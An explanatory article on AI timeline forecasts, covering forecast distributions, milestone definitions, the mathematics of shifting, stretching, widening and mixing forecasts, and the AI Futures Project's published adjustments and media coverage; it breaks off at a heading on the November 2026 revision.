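# Adjusting AI timeline forecasts: how far forecasters move their dates, and why

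## What an AI timeline forecast is, and what it means to adjust one

In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, added a year to every date the group's computer model gave him for the automation of AI research. His middle estimate for AI that can do all of an AI company's coding went from 2029 to 2030, and his estimate for AI that can do all of the company's research went from 2030 to 2031.

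An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. People have made such estimates for decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the post in which Kokotajlo announced that he had moved his forecast by one year, describes several very different methods. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the processing speed of the brain, and in 1988 he predicted human-level machines for 2010. In 1999 he changed that to 2040. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a human brain, and her middle estimate was 2050. Other forecasters survey researchers, or extend the trend in AI companies' revenue until it amounts to most of the world economy, which at 2025 growth rates would happen around the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project extends the trend in how well AI does on coding tasks.

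An adjustment is a change that a forecaster makes by judgment to a method's result before reporting what they believe. Forecasters often make adjustments because no method accounts for everything that matters.

### One forecast, many dates

A forecaster who answers "2030" usually has in mind a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over all the dates when the event might happen. Here is a made-up example.

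| When the milestone arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2031 | 8% | 63% |
| 2032 | 7% | 70% |
| 2033–2037 | 12% | 82% |
| 2038–2050 | 10% | 92% |
| After 2050, or never | 8% | 100% |

The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028. The median date, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%, is around the middle of 2030. The 10th percentile is the end of 2027 and the 90th is about 2048, so this forecaster thinks the milestone has an 80% chance of arriving between those two dates. She can't usefully give an average date, because she assigns some probability to the milestone never arriving.

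Her mode comes two years before her median, and real forecasts are lopsided in the same way, because there is a limit to how much faster than expected progress can go but no limit to how much slower. Someone planning a project might list steps that add up to four months and still expect it to take six, because something will go wrong. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave another reason why AI forecasts have a long right tail. In its model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, which spreads late dates over more years. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, put his median for full coding automation in mid-2032, with his 10th percentile five years earlier, in mid-2027, and his 90th percentile more than fifty years later, in 2085.

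Even forecasters known for short timelines hold distributions this wide. In the discussion of Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay on planning under such uncertainty, Kokotajlo's distribution works out to a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after, leaving 24% after January 2037.

### Four milestones

A date means nothing until the forecaster says what is supposed to happen on it. Four milestones recur in the forecasts that follow.

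The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes Automated Coder (AC) as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's model uses a stricter test, in which an AI placed in a present-day company and allowed to use 5% of its computing power must get as much coding done alone as the human coders would without any AI.

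Superhuman coder (SC) is the older and somewhat more demanding milestone. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, published in April 2025, defined it as an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. Specifically, the AI had to match a company whose coders were all as good as its best one, worked 30 times as fast, and were each copied 30 times.

Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) extends the idea from coding to research as a whole. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe it as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides coding ability, it requires what the group calls research taste, or skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.

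Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the leading human experts at nearly every kind of mental task. In the model, an AI meets this standard if it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. In the group's charts, "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means TED-AI. Superintelligence (ASI), a later milestone, is far better than the best humans at all of these tasks.

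Small differences in a question's wording can shift a forecast by decades. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 when the question was about machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 when it was about automating all human occupations. The medians are 69 years apart, though many readers would take the two questions to mean the same thing.

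The direction of an adjustment also depends on the milestone. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AC was about a year and a half later than his model's, while his median for TED-AI was about a year and a half earlier. One therefore has to name the milestone before asking whether his forecast is more cautious than the model's.

### From a trend to a date

A quantitative model needs a measured quantity to start from. In 2025 the AI Futures Project used the time horizon, which is the length of coding task an AI can complete, measured by how long a human would need for it. The testing organization METR tracks this figure. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* defends a straight line on a graph as a great place for a forecast to start. The forecaster then picks a threshold that represents the milestone and extends the line until it reaches that threshold.

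The simplest worked case comes from August 2026, in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It replaces time horizon with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Then

$$\text{months until AC} = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{U_{AC}-1}{U_{now}-1}\right)$$

where $d$ is the doubling time, $U_{now}$ is the uplift today and $U_{AC}$ is the uplift at which a company could do without human coders. Kokotajlo's middle guesses were 5 months, 2x and 20x. The fraction is 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and so AC arrives in spring 2028.

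All three inputs are partly guesses. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as something like a lower bound on present uplift, while Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4x in an internal survey. Putting those values into the same formula gives spring 2030 and autumn 2027, respectively. Modellers therefore give each parameter a range instead of a single value, draw a value from every range, run the model, and repeat the process many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). Together, the dates from all the runs form the model's distribution.

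A forecaster can also set every parameter to its median and run the model once. The resulting date can be well off the median of the simulated runs, even though every input is a median. Suppose a milestone needs two independent breakthroughs, each with a median date of 2030. The single run gives 2030, but the chance that both have happened by then is only 25%, so the median date for the milestone is later.

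The assumed shape of the trend can affect a forecast more than any parameter does. Kokotajlo's December 2025 model assumed that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. When he switched to a constant doubling rate and changed nothing else, his date for AC moved from 2029 to 2034, a shift five times as large as the adjustment he then made by hand.

### Model output and all-things-considered forecast

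The model output is the forecast that the simulation produces. The all-things-considered forecast is what the forecaster believes after allowing for whatever the model leaves out, and the adjustment is the difference between the two. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the forecasting company FutureSearch reported a model output of 2032 for the superhuman coder milestone and an all-things-considered forecast of 2033. The extra year was mostly for possible events that the model could not represent: government intervention, a war over Taiwan, or the leading companies running into trouble or putting their effort elsewhere.

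The two are less distinct than their names suggest, because forecasters also use judgment to set the model's parameters. Staff surveys at Anthropic, after a correction, implied that uplift was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought progress was slower. That choice delays AC by about six months in the formula above. His open adjustment that August moved the model's AC date only one month earlier, so a reader who looked only at that adjustment would miss most of the judgment in the forecast.

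### The headlines of January 2026

Newspaper coverage of the December 2025 model involved nearly all of these distinctions. *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group known, has AI automating coding early in 2027 and reaching superintelligence within about a year. Kokotajlo's median year was 2027 when drafting began in early 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication in April 2025. Lifland has said that redating a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work. In the AXRP podcast interview *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he described 2027 as close to the team's modal year at the time.

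After the new model came out, the Irish Examiner carried the Guardian's story as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which said Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the earlier date of 2027 with the new dates, the 2030s for coding and 2034 for superintelligence, and reported a delay of about three years. In Japan, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, by the technology editor 一色 (Isshiki, 2026), gave the new dates as May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for superintelligence, and called it a delay of about four years.

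The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) identifies two mix-ups in this coverage. First, the stories compared an old modal year with a new date from a single run of the model, with every parameter at its middle value. Second, the stories were about Kokotajlo, but the run used Lifland's parameter values, which the group's website displayed by default. Comparing each man's median with his own earlier median gives a different result.

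| Comparison | April 2025 | January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median for TED-AI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years |
| Press, coding automation | 2027 (mode) | May 2031 (single run) | about 4 years |
| Press, superintelligence | late 2027 (scenario) | July 2034 (single run) | about 6.5 years |

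Both forecasters had moved their dates later, so the newspapers had the direction right, and The Independent's figure of three years falls between the two true figures. But the coverage overstated Kokotajlo's change, and by a lot for anyone who compared 2034 with 2027. The forecaster in the made-up table could be misreported in the same way without changing her mind at all. If a reporter quoted her mode this year and her median next year, she would appear to have moved her forecast two years later.

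Judging by the Romanian summary in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, the Guardian did report that 2027 was only a "most likely" guess. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It wrote to every publication. One replied and denied that anything was wrong, according to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

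### Adjustments, updates and changed questions

An adjustment is the difference, at one moment, between a model's output and what its user believes. An update is a change in belief over time in response to new evidence. Kokotajlo's move from 2028 to the end of 2030, which took nine months, was mostly an update.

An unusually clear update came in November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive model-based forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon. Kokotajlo had previously given SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the authors now think it will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give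 TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A model's output can also change because its makers fix mistakes in it. With Lifland's parameters, the model of December 2025 put the superhuman coder about five years later than one version of its predecessor had. The group attributed about two of those years to a smaller speedup from AI helping to develop AI, partly because it had found a bug and a hidden assumption that software research never gets harder. Only about 0.6 of a year came from AI progressing more slowly on METR's measure than expected. A forecaster who had already allowed for mistakes in the model by judgment should move her own forecast by less than the model's output changed.

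Sometimes forecasters change the question they are answering. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the authors assumed they did not. The group then decided to forecast for a world in which AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If FutureSearch adopted that definition, most of the extra year in its forecast would disappear, even though it would have learned nothing new about AI.

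## Shifting, stretching, widening and mixing: what each does to the probabilities

Two forecasters can both move their median from four years away to five and still differ almost fourfold on the chance that the milestone arrives within two years, if they change the rest of the distribution differently.

### An example forecast

Let $T$ be the time remaining until the milestone, in years from today, and let $F(t)$ be the probability that $T$ is at most $t$. ($F$ is the "running total" column of the made-up table above, written as a function.) The example in this section is a lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of $T$ follows a bell curve. Such a distribution gives no probability to the past and has a long right tail. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, use it to forecast the first hard freeze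 of the Norwegian autumn. Its formula is

$$F(t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln t - \xi}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the running total of the standard bell curve, $\xi$ is the logarithm of the median, and $\tau$ is the standard deviation on the logarithmic scale.

With a median of 4 years and $\tau = 0.8$, the milestone has roughly a two-thirds chance of arriving between 1.8 and 8.9 years from now, which is within a factor of $e^{0.8} \approx 2.2$ of the median. The chance that it arrives within two years is $\Phi((\ln 2 - \ln 4)/0.8) = \Phi(-0.87)$, or 19%.

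### The four forms

A **shift** by $m$ years moves every date by the same amount:

$$F_{\text{shift}}(t) = F(t-m)$$

With a shift of one year, the new chance of arrival within two years is the old chance of arrival within one.

A **stretch** by a factor $k$ multiplies every remaining time by $k$:

$$F_{\text{stretch}}(t) = F(t/k)$$

A lognormal stays lognormal when stretched. Its $\xi$ rises by $\ln k$ and its $\tau$ doesn't change.

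**Widening** pushes early dates earlier and late dates later. One exact version keeps the median $M$ where it is and raises each date's ratio to the median to a power $c$ greater than 1:

$$F_{\text{wide}}(t) = F\!\left(M\,(t/M)^{1/c}\right)$$

For a lognormal, this multiplies $\tau$ by $c$.

A **mixture** gives weight $w$ to the original forecast and the rest to another distribution $G$:

$$F_{\text{mix}}(t) = wF(t) + (1-w)G(t)$$

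In the table, the shift is one year and the stretch is a factor of 1.25. The mixture gives 80% weight to the original distribution and 20% to a slower lognormal with a median of 20 years and the same $\tau$. The shift, stretch and mixture each move the median to about 5 years. The widening raises $\tau$ from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Forecast | Median | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | After 20 years |
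|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 4 years | 4% | 19% | 87% | 2% |
| Shift of 1 year | 5 years | 0% | 4% | 84% | 3% |
| Stretch of 1.25 | 5 years | 2% | 13% | 81% | 4% |
| 80/20 mixture | 5 years | 3% | 15% | 74% | 12% |
| Widening to 1.2 | 4 years | 12% | 28% | 78% | 9% |

### Where the probability goes

The shift removes almost four-fifths of the chance of arrival within two years. The stretch removes about a third, and the mixture a fifth. However slow the alternative forecast is, a mixture can never remove a larger share than the weight it gives that forecast, because the original forecast keeps the rest.

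The order reverses at the late end. The unadjusted 90th percentile is 11 years away. The shift moves it to 12, the stretch to 14 and the mixture to nearly 23. Whether a forecaster shifted or mixed therefore matters a great deal both to someone deciding whether to have an emergency plan ready by next year and to someone deciding whether to start a twenty-year project, though it affects their decisions differently.

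A pure one-year shift later implies that nothing can happen for a year, and that the outlook will then be exactly what the model gives today. It also narrows the forecast's spread relative to the wait, since the 90th percentile goes from 7.8 times as far away as the 10th to only 5 times. Few people who add a year out of caution mean to claim either. Kokotajlo evidently didn't. His one-year shift, dated 30 December 2025, would by itself have left no probability before the end of 2026, but *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* records that he also widened the result, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050.

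Shifting earlier has the opposite problem. If the example forecaster moves every date one year earlier, 4% of her probability lands in the past. She has to delete that part and scale up the rest, so her adjustment is no longer exactly a shift.

Stretching avoids both problems, and it also resembles the way forecasters differ from one another. In *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil of when remote work will be automated, and finds that they have the same kind of shape, "just stretched differently". A stretch is also easy to interpret. If progress ran at 80% of the speed the model assumes, for example, everything would take 25% longer.

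In the example, widening the forecast keeps the median at 4 years but raises the chance of arrival within two years from 19% to 28%. The most likely moment of arrival moves from about 2.1 years away to less than one, while the average wait grows from 5.5 years to 8.2. Widening is easy to mistake for a move later, since people tend to hear "I am less sure than my model" as caution about early dates.

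### When mixing adds too much spread

A mixture's long tail comes partly from the slow alternative and partly from a general property of averaging probabilities. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) show in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a mixture of calibrated forecasts is too wide, where calibrated means that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. Their test uses the cumulative probability that each forecast had assigned by the time the event occurred. For a calibrated forecaster, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a variance of 1/12, but for a mixture of calibrated forecasts they bunch toward the middle and have a smaller variance. This happens because each forecast is already wide enough to cover its own errors, and averaging adds the distance between the forecasts.

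The 80/20 mixture can still be reasonable. The result assumes calibrated components, and a forecaster usually mixes in a slower alternative because she suspects that her model is overconfident. Gneiting and Ranjan offer the extra spread as one reason why mixing works so well in practice, where the component forecasts are often too narrow. But if she has already given the model's parameters very broad ranges because the model might be wrong, and then mixes in a slow scenario for the same reason, she counts the same doubt twice, and her final distribution will be wider than her actual uncertainty.

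There are also other ways to combine the same two forecasts with the same weights. Cunen and colleagues describe one they call Gaussian pooling. In its simplest version, it converts each probability into a position on the bell curve, averages the positions, and converts back:

$$F_{\text{pool}}(t) = \Phi\!\left(w\,\Phi^{-1}(F(t)) + (1-w)\,\Phi^{-1}(G(t))\right)$$

Gaussian pooling of the example's two lognormals gives a lognormal with a median of 5.5 years and the original $\tau$ of 0.8, which is equivalent to stretching the original forecast by a factor of 1.38. The chance of arrival within two years is 10%, compared with 15% for the ordinary mixture, and the chance of a wait longer than twenty years is 5%, compared with 12%. The statement "I put 80% on my model and 20% on a slower one" therefore leaves the forecast ambiguous. In ordinary speech it means the mixture, in which one of the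 two models is right, whereas Gaussian pooling commits the forecaster to a single model between them.

### A year, or a percentage

A shift and a stretch can give the same median today and different ones later. If the model's median is $M$ years away, adding $m$ years has the same effect on the median as stretching the timeline by a factor of $1 + m/M$. If $m$ is fixed at one year, that factor grows quickly as $M$ shrinks.

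| Model's median is | Adding 1 year lengthens the wait by | A 25% stretch adds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years away | 5% | 5 years |
| 4 years away | 25% | 1 year |
| 2 years away | 50% | 6 months |
| 6 months away | 200% | 6 weeks |

Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 was thirty years away, so adding a year would have lengthened the wait by about 3%. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected SAR, a different and narrower milestone, to arrive in 2027, at most fourteen months later. Adding a year to that forecast would roughly double the wait, or more than double it. Lifland's own median had been around 2030 until then, according to a post of his that thezvi quotes in *Quickly, There's No Time*. With that revision, one year went from less than a third of his expected wait to about all of it.

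A forecaster who has added a year to her model's date since 2020 has made a larger adjustment, relative to the time remaining, each time that date came closer. She may not have noticed, since the number never changed. New evidence can also shift a forecast by more than the margin within months. By the AI Futures Project's account, Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, more than the year he had added by hand in December.

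Whether the margin should shrink as the wait gets shorter depends on what it is for. Some delays have a fixed length. If a company always spends three months testing a finished system before using it, those three months remain however near the system is. Most reasons for a margin aren't like that. FutureSearch's extra year was mostly for events such as a war over Taiwan, which is less likely to break out in the next eighteen months than in the next seven years, so an allowance for such events should shrink with the wait. So should an allowance for progress being slower than the model assumes, because that error builds up over the time remaining.

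A stretch needs a starting point, and the wrong one can put a forecast off by months. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A pace of 65% is a stretch of 1/0.65, or 1.54. They calculated that at that pace the scenario's 2027 events would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Those dates fit a stretch that starts in April 2025, when the scenario came out, which turns the 21 months to January 2027 into 32. Stretching only the time left in February 2026 would turn ten and a half months into sixteen and put the start of those events in mid-2027. That is half a year too early, because it assumes that progress had matched the scenario until February.

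### What happens as the date gets closer

Suppose a model correctly puts the median at January 2030 at every revision. A forecaster who always adds a year reports January 2031, whether she is forecasting in 2026, 2028 or December 2029. She can never report a median less than a year away, however good the model is. A forecaster who always stretches the remaining time by a factor of 1.25 also reports January 2031 in January 2026, but her date converges on the model's as the milestone approaches, moving to mid-2030 in January 2028 and the end of March 2030 in January 2029.

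A forecaster does worse if she adds the margin to her own last published date. She reports 2031 in January 2026, 2032 in January 2027 and 2033 in January 2028, and the milestone stays five years away for as long as she keeps revising this way. Repeated stretching causes a similar error. Four stretches by a factor of 1.25, each applied to the previous result, multiply the original wait by 2.44. She can avoid both errors by applying every adjustment to the unadjusted model output.

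A date that keeps receding isn't proof of this mistake, however. Time that passes without the milestone arriving is itself evidence, and it moves an honest forecast later. If $s$ years have gone by, the chance of arrival by year $t$ becomes

$$F(t \mid T > s) = \frac{F(t) - F(s)}{1 - F(s)}$$

In the unadjusted example, after two years without the milestone, the median moves from 4 years after the starting date to almost 4.9. This delay of about ten months comes entirely from the milestone not having happened in those two years.

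The adjusted forecasts change in different ways as time passes without arrival. A forecaster who shifts her model's dates by one year has ruled out arrival in the first year, so a first year without arrival gives her no new information. At the end of that year, her forecast is the one her model gave at the start, with a median four years away. If she then shifts by another year, the median is five years away again. In a mixture, the weight on the slow alternative rises from 20% at the start to 24% after two years without arrival and 33% after four, because a long wait is more likely under the slow alternative. A forecaster who uses a mixture and also raises that weight by hand because the milestone is late counts the lateness twice.

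### Cutting percentage points at fixed dates

Many forecasters adjust the probabilities directly instead of thinking in margins. They look at the probability the model gives for some year, find it too high, and write down a lower one. The same cut in percentage points is equivalent to a different shift in dates depending on the year. Taking ten points off the example forecast at two years has the same effect there as shifting it by about seven months. At four years the equivalent shift is nine months, and at ten years it is 2.7 years. The curve is flat in the tail, so a small vertical change there corresponds to a long horizontal one.

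Subtracting ten points at every date is impossible because the example gives a 4% chance of arrival within one year, which would become −6%. The total would also never rise above 90%, leaving a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives. If the forecaster believes in that 10% chance, she can instead use a mixture in which $G$ is zero at all dates. This multiplies every probability by 0.9 and takes only two points off the two-year chance.

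Statisticians handle this by passing the probabilities through a curve that sends 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. Gneiting and Ranjan use a flexible family of such curves, the running totals of beta distributions. Squaring is the simplest member of the family that lowers every probability between 0 and 1. It is the right correction when a model covers only one of two independent breakthroughs on the same schedule, as in the previous section's example. There, it lowers the two-year chance by 15 or 16 points but the ten-year chance by only 11.

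A single shift in a forecast can lower the probabilities for different dates by different amounts. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowers the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. This was an update on a year's evidence, not a safety margin, but the arithmetic is the same. A lognormal drawn through the two older figures, counting from January 2025, has a median of 8 years and a $\tau$ of about 1.03. Shifting that curve one year later gives 17% and 45%, very close to the new figures. Stretching it enough to give 45% for 2033 gives 21% for 2029, which fits less well. Two probabilities can't establish the shape of a whole distribution, so this shows only that cuts of ten and five percentage points can both amount to a delay of about a year.

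### What a forecaster has to report

If a forecaster publishes a median of four years before adjusting and five afterwards, a reader can't tell whether she shifted, stretched or mixed. Other percentiles help distinguish the three methods. In the example, the 10th percentile starts at 1.4 years and moves to 2.4 under the shift, 1.8 under the stretch and 1.6 under the mixture. The 90th percentile distinguishes them even better. To be useful, what she publishes therefore needs to include at least the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of both the model output and the all-things-considered forecast. Both need to use the same milestone and the same assumptions about government slowdowns, and she needs to give the date from which she counts.

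The forecaster has to state some choices in words because the percentiles don't show them. To predict her next forecast, a reader needs to know whether she will keep the margin fixed in years or as a proportion, and whether she starts from fresh model output each time. If she mixed in another distribution, the reader needs that distribution, its weight and the method of combining. If she used two forms of adjustment, their order matters. Adding a year to a four-year median and then stretching by 1.25 gives 6.25 years, while stretching first gives 6.

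In Lifland's December 2025 figures, his adjustment moved the AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He must have lengthened the tail separately. A single shift would have moved both dates by the same amount, but the median moved by about a year and a half and the 90th percentile by 23 years. A single stretch doesn't fit either, because the wait until the median grew by about a third and the wait until the 90th percentile by more than 60%. To work out how much early probability he removed, a reader would also need the model's 10th percentile to compare with his.

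## How large published adjustments are, and how they have fared

Most forecasters publish only their final forecast, so readers have to guess how far they adjusted it. The AI Futures Project is the main exception. Since April 2025, its members have repeatedly published a model's output alongside their own view, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a January 2026 clarification, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. FutureSearch did the same for the superhuman coder milestone.

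| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Model output | Adjusted forecast | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lifland | April 2025 | SC, median | December 2028 | 2030 | The model may be confused or incomplete |
| FutureSearch | 2025 | SC, median | 2032 | 2033 | War, regulation, company troubles |
| Eli Lifland | December 2025 | AC, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 | Unknown model mistakes, scarce data |
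| Eli Lifland | December 2025 | AC, 90th percentile | 2062 | 2085 | None given separately |
| Eli Lifland | January 2026 | TED-AI, median | about mid-2036 | January 2035 | Model omits automation of hardware and the economy |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | December 2025 | AC, median | 2029 | 2030 | Caution, among other things |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | December 2025 | SAR, median | 2030 | 2031 | The same |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | December 2025 | "Things going crazy" by end of 2026 | lower, not stated | 9% | More uncertainty in both directions |
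| Daniel Kokotajlo | December 2025 | No AGI even in 2050 | lower, not stated | 6% | The same |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | August 2026 | AC, median | the model's date | one month earlier | Pace of progress compared with AI 2027 |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | AC by January 2030 | 70% | 60% | Model seems too confident |
| Brendan Halstead | August 2026 | AC by January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% | The same |

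### One month to a year and a half

The medians moved by between one month and a year and a half. As a share of the time remaining, Lifland's moves in 2025 were the largest, at about 40% in April and a third in December. Kokotajlo's one-year shift added 29% to his wait for AC and 22% to his wait for SAR, which he expected later. FutureSearch's one-year shift added about 14%. Kokotajlo's one-month shift in August 2026 shortened his wait by roughly 5%. Where a forecaster named only a year, these calculations use the middle of that year, as the AI Futures Project does in its graphs.

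The size of Lifland's April adjustment depends on which of the group's two published models is the baseline. Their median dates for the superhuman coder were 2027 and 2028. Compared with the 2027 model, he more than doubled the time until a superhuman coder arrives.

Halstead's cuts are harder to compare with the others because he made them in percentage points. A lognormal fitted to the model's two figures has its median around June 2028, and one fitted to his figures has its median about six months later, around the end of November. But the date by which AC is 80% likely moved from mid-2031 to January 2035. Lifland's December adjustment also moved the late dates more than the median. Both men doubted the model much more about the late dates than about the middle ones.

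The adjustments toward later dates all apply to the time until coding is automated or, in Kokotajlo's case, to the whole forecast. For the period after coding is automated, the same people shorten the model's forecast. With Lifland's parameters, the model's medians for AC and TED-AI were about five and a half years apart, while his own were two and a half years apart. The gap between two medians isn't exactly the median length of takeoff, but he clearly cut takeoff by about half, which is a bigger change than any of the adjustments to the coding date. The summary that Lifland "adds a year and a half" leaves this out.

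He similarly raised the chance that superintelligence follows AC within three years, from 43% to 60%. Kokotajlo moved some probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones. Halstead gave each simulated takeoff a maximum length, equally likely to be two years, five years, ten years or unlimited. He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, in case real research has delays that an idealized model leaves out.

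All these margins are small compared with the same forecasters' revisions. Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2032 in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. In the first quarter of 2026, it moved about a year and a half earlier. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2030 in November 2020.

### Forecasters who give one number

Outside the AI Futures Project, few forecasters publish both a model's output and their own adjusted forecast. The research organization Epoch AI publishes a model with a warning that its outputs aren't its authors' all-things-considered views, but the warning doesn't include the size of the adjustment. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, remarked in November 2026 that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The word "naively" suggests that she discounts this evidence, but her remark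 doesn't include a number for the discount. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus combine many people's answers, so there is usually no single model from which to measure an adjustment.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research publishes detailed numbers, but they are mostly revisions to his earlier forecasts. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he reported that he had expected AI's time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it turned out to be around 20 times as long. He then revised his forecasts toward faster progress. This doesn't show whether he sets his forecasts earlier or later than his own calculations suggest.

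### The tournament gap

The largest gap between a model's forecast and forecasters' own beliefs comes from people who never saw the model. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade one another. Some questions were about spending on the largest AI training runs and how fast algorithms improve.

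In May 2023 Epoch released its Direct Approach model, which requires both of those quantities as inputs. It estimates how much computation a transformative AI would take to train and when a developer will be able to afford it. Hadshar and the institute put the tournament's answers into the model, left most of Epoch's other settings alone, and compared the output with what the forecasters had said about transformative AI in a survey after the tournament.

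| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, from the model with their inputs | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2070, from the model with their inputs | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070, as they stated it | 3.75% | 16% |

With Epoch's own inputs, the model's median was 2036. The forecasters' inputs were much more conservative, chiefly because the forecasters expected spending to grow slowly. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% a year, compared with Epoch's 34% to 91%. Even these inputs gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters put the chance at 3.75%. To get from 53% to 3.75% by mixing the model with a scenario in which transformative AI does not arrive by 2070, a forecaster would have to give the model a weight of 7%. The experts' figures imply a weight of about 25%.

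This wasn't a deliberate adjustment, because the forecasters had finished in October 2022, seven months before the model existed. Many of them might also have rejected its premise that enough computation produces transformative AI. Some of the gap may come from the definitions. The survey used an economic one, a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous record, and a developer could train a very capable system without the economy growing that fast. The stated probabilities were rather imprecise too. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for such growth by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than the 3.75% they later gave for 2070.

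One of the inputs can be checked. The superforecasters' median for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch already put the 2023 figure at $60 million. Their input was therefore too low, and correcting it would raise the model's 53%. The superforecasters had erred toward slow progress on this input even before they applied their much larger discount.

### A verdict in favour of later dates

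In December 2025, Lifland wrote that he was glad he had moved his April forecast for the superhuman coder later, because 2030 now looked "more right" to him than the model's December 2028. The group's new model gave December 2031 when run once with every parameter set to his median.

He deserved some credit for this. He had added time partly because the old model might contain undiscovered mistakes, and the group then found some. Fixing them moved the model's date later by more than the slow benchmark results did, so he had correctly predicted the direction of the change. But he was comparing his forecast with another of his own group's forecasts, not with a real outcome. No superhuman coder had arrived, and the predicted date had not yet passed. If the new model's date was too late, the time he added only looked right because he compared it with another wrong forecast.

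The December margins looked worse by 2 April 2026. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for AC was by then mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In December, the two men had taken model outputs of 2029 and late 2030 and moved them later. Their new medians were earlier than those outputs, so in three months new evidence had moved each man's forecast earlier by more than his margin. The evidence was mostly that AI's time horizon on coding tasks was growing faster than they had assumed.

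Kokotajlo wrote in December that he had private information pointing toward shorter timelines, and that he expected to move his forecast somewhat earlier when he revisited it in one to three months. A forecaster who expects to move her forecast earlier should already have done so. If she thinks that in March she is equally likely to put the chance of AC by 2028 at 20% or at 40%, her estimate today should be 30%. Kokotajlo may have had good reasons for waiting, such as not wanting to publish a number that hinted at a secret. But to the extent that he expected to reverse part of the year he had added to his forecast, he had added too much.

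### The November 2026 revision

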